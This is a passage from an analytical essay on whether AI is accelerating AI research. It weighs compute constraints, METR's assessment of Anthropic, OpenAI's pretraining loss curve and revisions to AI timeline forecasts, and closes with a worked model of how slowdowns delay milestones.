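People who expect compute to be the binding constraint reply that researchers, human or artificial, have to test their ideas. Most of a developer's research compute already goes to experiments. If AI produces ten times as many ideas and the developer gets no more chips, the ideas have to wait. AI agents also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for the experiments they propose.

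How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labor and experimental compute. If labor increased tenfold while experimental compute stayed the same, research output under the constant-elasticity formula with equal weights would grow by a factor of 1.8 at an elasticity of 0.5, 3.2 at an elasticity of 1, and 4.3 at an elasticity of 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labor could more than double output without more compute.

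Supporters of the software view can reply that better researchers use less compute because they choose experiments well and need fewer of them. This is plausible but may have limits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has so far always happened while compute was growing. They measure that progress by the training compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The compute needed fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or 2.5× a year, but nobody knows how much of that progress would have happened with 2019 chips.

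### Progress at Anthropic

The best evidence on this dispute comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, holding about 15 interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, hiring and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

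If this is right, progress was not proportional to compute. Earlier evidence also pointed against the proportional model. Epoch AI found that several measures of capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which conflicts with the steady growth that Whitfill and colleagues assumed. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown 10× a year and suggests that AI may depend less on compute than people thought. By the formula above, that growth would require research compute to grow more than 13× a year, while OpenAI's total compute has grown about 4×. Part of the extra speed came from reinforcement learning, though, which had room to grow only while it was a small part of the training budget.

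In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what METR's estimate would mean for research labor. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If training compute normally grows 4× a year and algorithms improve 3.5×, effective compute grows 14×. Doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale means growth of 14², or 196×. If compute still grows 4×, algorithms have to supply the other 49×, which means improving 3.1 times as fast as before on a logarithmic scale. This is near the top of Cotra's own range of 2.5 to 3 times.

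Labor has to speed up more than algorithms do because it is only one of the inputs to finding better algorithms. If labor and experimental compute are equally important and have an elasticity of one, the speedup in labor is the square of the speedup in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's figures, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

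Kwa (2026), also of METR, estimated the effect of coding agents from how much code Anthropic's contributors merged, which was eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code is as good as the old, every economic model Kwa tried implies that the agents at least doubled each researcher's output. Other METR staff disagree with the assumptions, and the estimated multiplier is far below 10 in any case.

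METR's result also bears on the elasticity. If the elasticity between research labor and experiments were 0.5, faster labor alone could at most double the rate of algorithmic progress, which would not be enough to double the overall pace. So either the elasticity is higher than 0.5, or the acceleration is smaller than 1.9 or has other causes. METR's own analysis allows for a smaller acceleration, since its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and the figure was only 1.4 when every developer's models were included.

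A good alternative explanation is that Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread dating from 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores also accelerated twofold in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Each company sped up once, by about the same amount, but Anthropic didn't do so until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

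METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it thinks AI now accounts for most of it. Readers cannot fully check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

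An outside forecaster should probably accept that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but put much less trust in the exact speedup factor. Anthropic's compute was growing fast throughout, so the assessment is evidence that labor can add to progress while compute grows. Nobody has yet seen what happens at a leading developer when compute growth slows sharply.

The numbers used for Cotra's argument show how large the disagreement is. Suppose the growth of training compute falls from 4× to 2× a year. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, effective compute grows 3.7× a year. If algorithms keep improving 3.5× a year, effective compute grows 7×. If AI keeps them improving 49× a year despite the shortage, it grows 98×, much faster than the 14× before the slowdown.

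### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published a second record, the loss of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onward, measured on the company's own code before any reinforcement learning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to this record, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

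The timing has a simpler explanation than AI-driven acceleration, although this looks like strong support for it. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem around March 2026 and could apply two years of ordinary human research and a store of unused compute all at once. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. That fits gw's account, but Mowshowitz also mentions concerns that the test set is small and that a change in how the models divide text into tokens may have distorted the curve.

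If the recent drop in loss is catching up, the fair measure of progress is the average over the whole record. Counting that record as three and a quarter slow years and nine fast months, loss fell by 0.047 a year, which is twice the rate of the slow period and less than a third of the recent rate. A line fitted in 2025 would have shown almost no progress, while one fitted to 2026 alone shows very rapid progress. The same steady research effort could have produced both trends if its results took a long time to appear.

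Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now estimates the acceleration in loss at four to ten times, depending on the fit, but sees no change of trend at that time in the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own index. METR's reading is more cautious than the rise in the top score from 160 in April to 174 in November would suggest, perhaps because a few new models barely move a fitted trend. Its tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to reason, and doing this better raises test scores without changing the loss.

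Loss clearly misses a lot about a model's capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that gap is worth more than a year and a half of progress. Much of the gap came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to METR, Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the speedup was less clear than OpenAI's.

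The gap between loss and capability helps forecasters judge what would happen if pretraining stalled. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open models built on equally good base models from different dates. Their capability scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading developers, a complete halt in pretraining would slow progress by about half. Ivanov isn't sure that it would hold, and without gains in pretraining the other methods might also reach their limits sooner.

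### Forecasts and their record

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts three times this year, each time toward earlier dates. One of its milestones is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

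Two of the changes behind that revision show how sensitive such dates are to assumptions. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, which shortens the wait for any given time horizon by 27%. He also lowered the time horizon needed for an automated coder, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, which brings the date forward by more than six months at four months per doubling.

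In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had begun to rely less on time horizons and more on how much AI was speeding up programmers, partly because nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder would need.

The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate for Anthropic to calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74.) That put the real world five months ahead of their scenario. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human ones working without AI. Before this update, even Kokotajlo,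 the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Three revisions in the same direction suggest that the group had given too little weight to fast progress, although three is a small sample. The latest revision depends heavily on a single report whose main evidence is secret, and the group published the revision quickly, warning that the modeling might contain errors. If nostalgebraist is right about Anthropic, much of the November change should be reversed.

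Still, people who expected slower progress have done worse. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, missed by the most, along with the general public. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts were closer but also underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd expected faster progress than most people, but he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score reached 94% in September.

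This record is a reason to doubt forecasts that assume a slowdown will arrive on time. But it covers only one 18-month period, and its forecasts were not independent, since one surprise in AI progress makes many of them wrong together. The period also came before most of the supply limits expected for 2028 and later. A review of aircraft speed forecasts in 1965 would have found that the optimists were usually right, even though speeds levelled off soon afterward.

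A total can also accelerate because its mix changes. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at a rate of 8× a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3–4× a year and Anthropic 10× throughout. The total sped up because Anthropic had become a larger part of it. A change in mix alone can't raise the total's growth rate above that of the fastest-growing company.

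### Putting weights on the outcomes

A forecaster who can't settle these disputes can still combine them. Take an invented milestone that needs 100 times more effective compute than today. Effective compute grows 4× a year, and a collision comes after two years. By then it has grown 16-fold, so the milestone is still a factor of 6.25 away. If growth continues at a factor of b a year, the total wait is

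t = 2 + ln 6.25 / ln b

Without a slowdown, b is 4 and the wait is 3.3 years. If growth stops for a year and then returns to 4× a year, the wait is 4.3 years. If growth slows to 2× a year, the wait is 4.6 years, and at 1.2× it is 12 years.

Over the five years after the collision, the one-year pause leaves an average slope of 0.8 times the old one. This narrowly qualifies as a new-architecture outcome if a new design brought the recovery. Growth of 2× gives 0.5 times the old slope, which counts as a compromise. Growth of 1.2× gives 0.13 times the old slope, barely above the cut-off for stagnation.

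The table shows what three forecasters would conclude if they put different weights on these four outcomes.

| No slowdown | One-year pause | Growth of 2× | Growth of 1.2× | Median wait | 90th percentile | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 30% | 5% | 4.3 years | 4.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 30% | 25% | 30% | 15% | 4.3 years | 12 years | 5.3 years |
| 15% | 25% | 30% | 30% | 4.6 years | 12 years | 6.6 years |

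The chance of near-stagnation rises sixfold from the top row to the bottom, yet the median moves by only four months. The average moves by more than two years, and the 90th percentile jumps from 4.6 years to 12 as soon as that chance passes 10%. Two forecasters can therefore agree on a median date and still disagree completely about how likely a long delay is. To push the median itself out to 12 years, someone would have to think near-stagnation more likely than not. (A real forecast would also allow for uncertainty about the growth factors and the date of the collision, which would smooth out these jumps.)

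The distance to the milestone matters just as much. The numbers below are the waits in years for milestones that need different amounts of effective compute, with everything else the same.

| Effective compute needed | No slowdown | One-year pause | Growth of 2× | Growth of 1.2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 20× | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 100× | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 12 |
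| 10,000× | 6.6 | 7.6 | 11.3 | 37 |

A milestone that needs less than a 16-fold increase arrives before the collision, so what happens at the collision can't affect it. A pause delays all later milestones by one year, while slower growth delays them more the further away they are. This is also why Whitfill and colleagues found longer delays for longer tasks and for higher success rates.

The same reasoning applies to the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. OpenAI's projected compute keeps growing at close to its old rate until about 2028, so the AI researcher would arrive before the slowdown. If the forecasts are two or three years too early, the slowdown could delay its arrival further.
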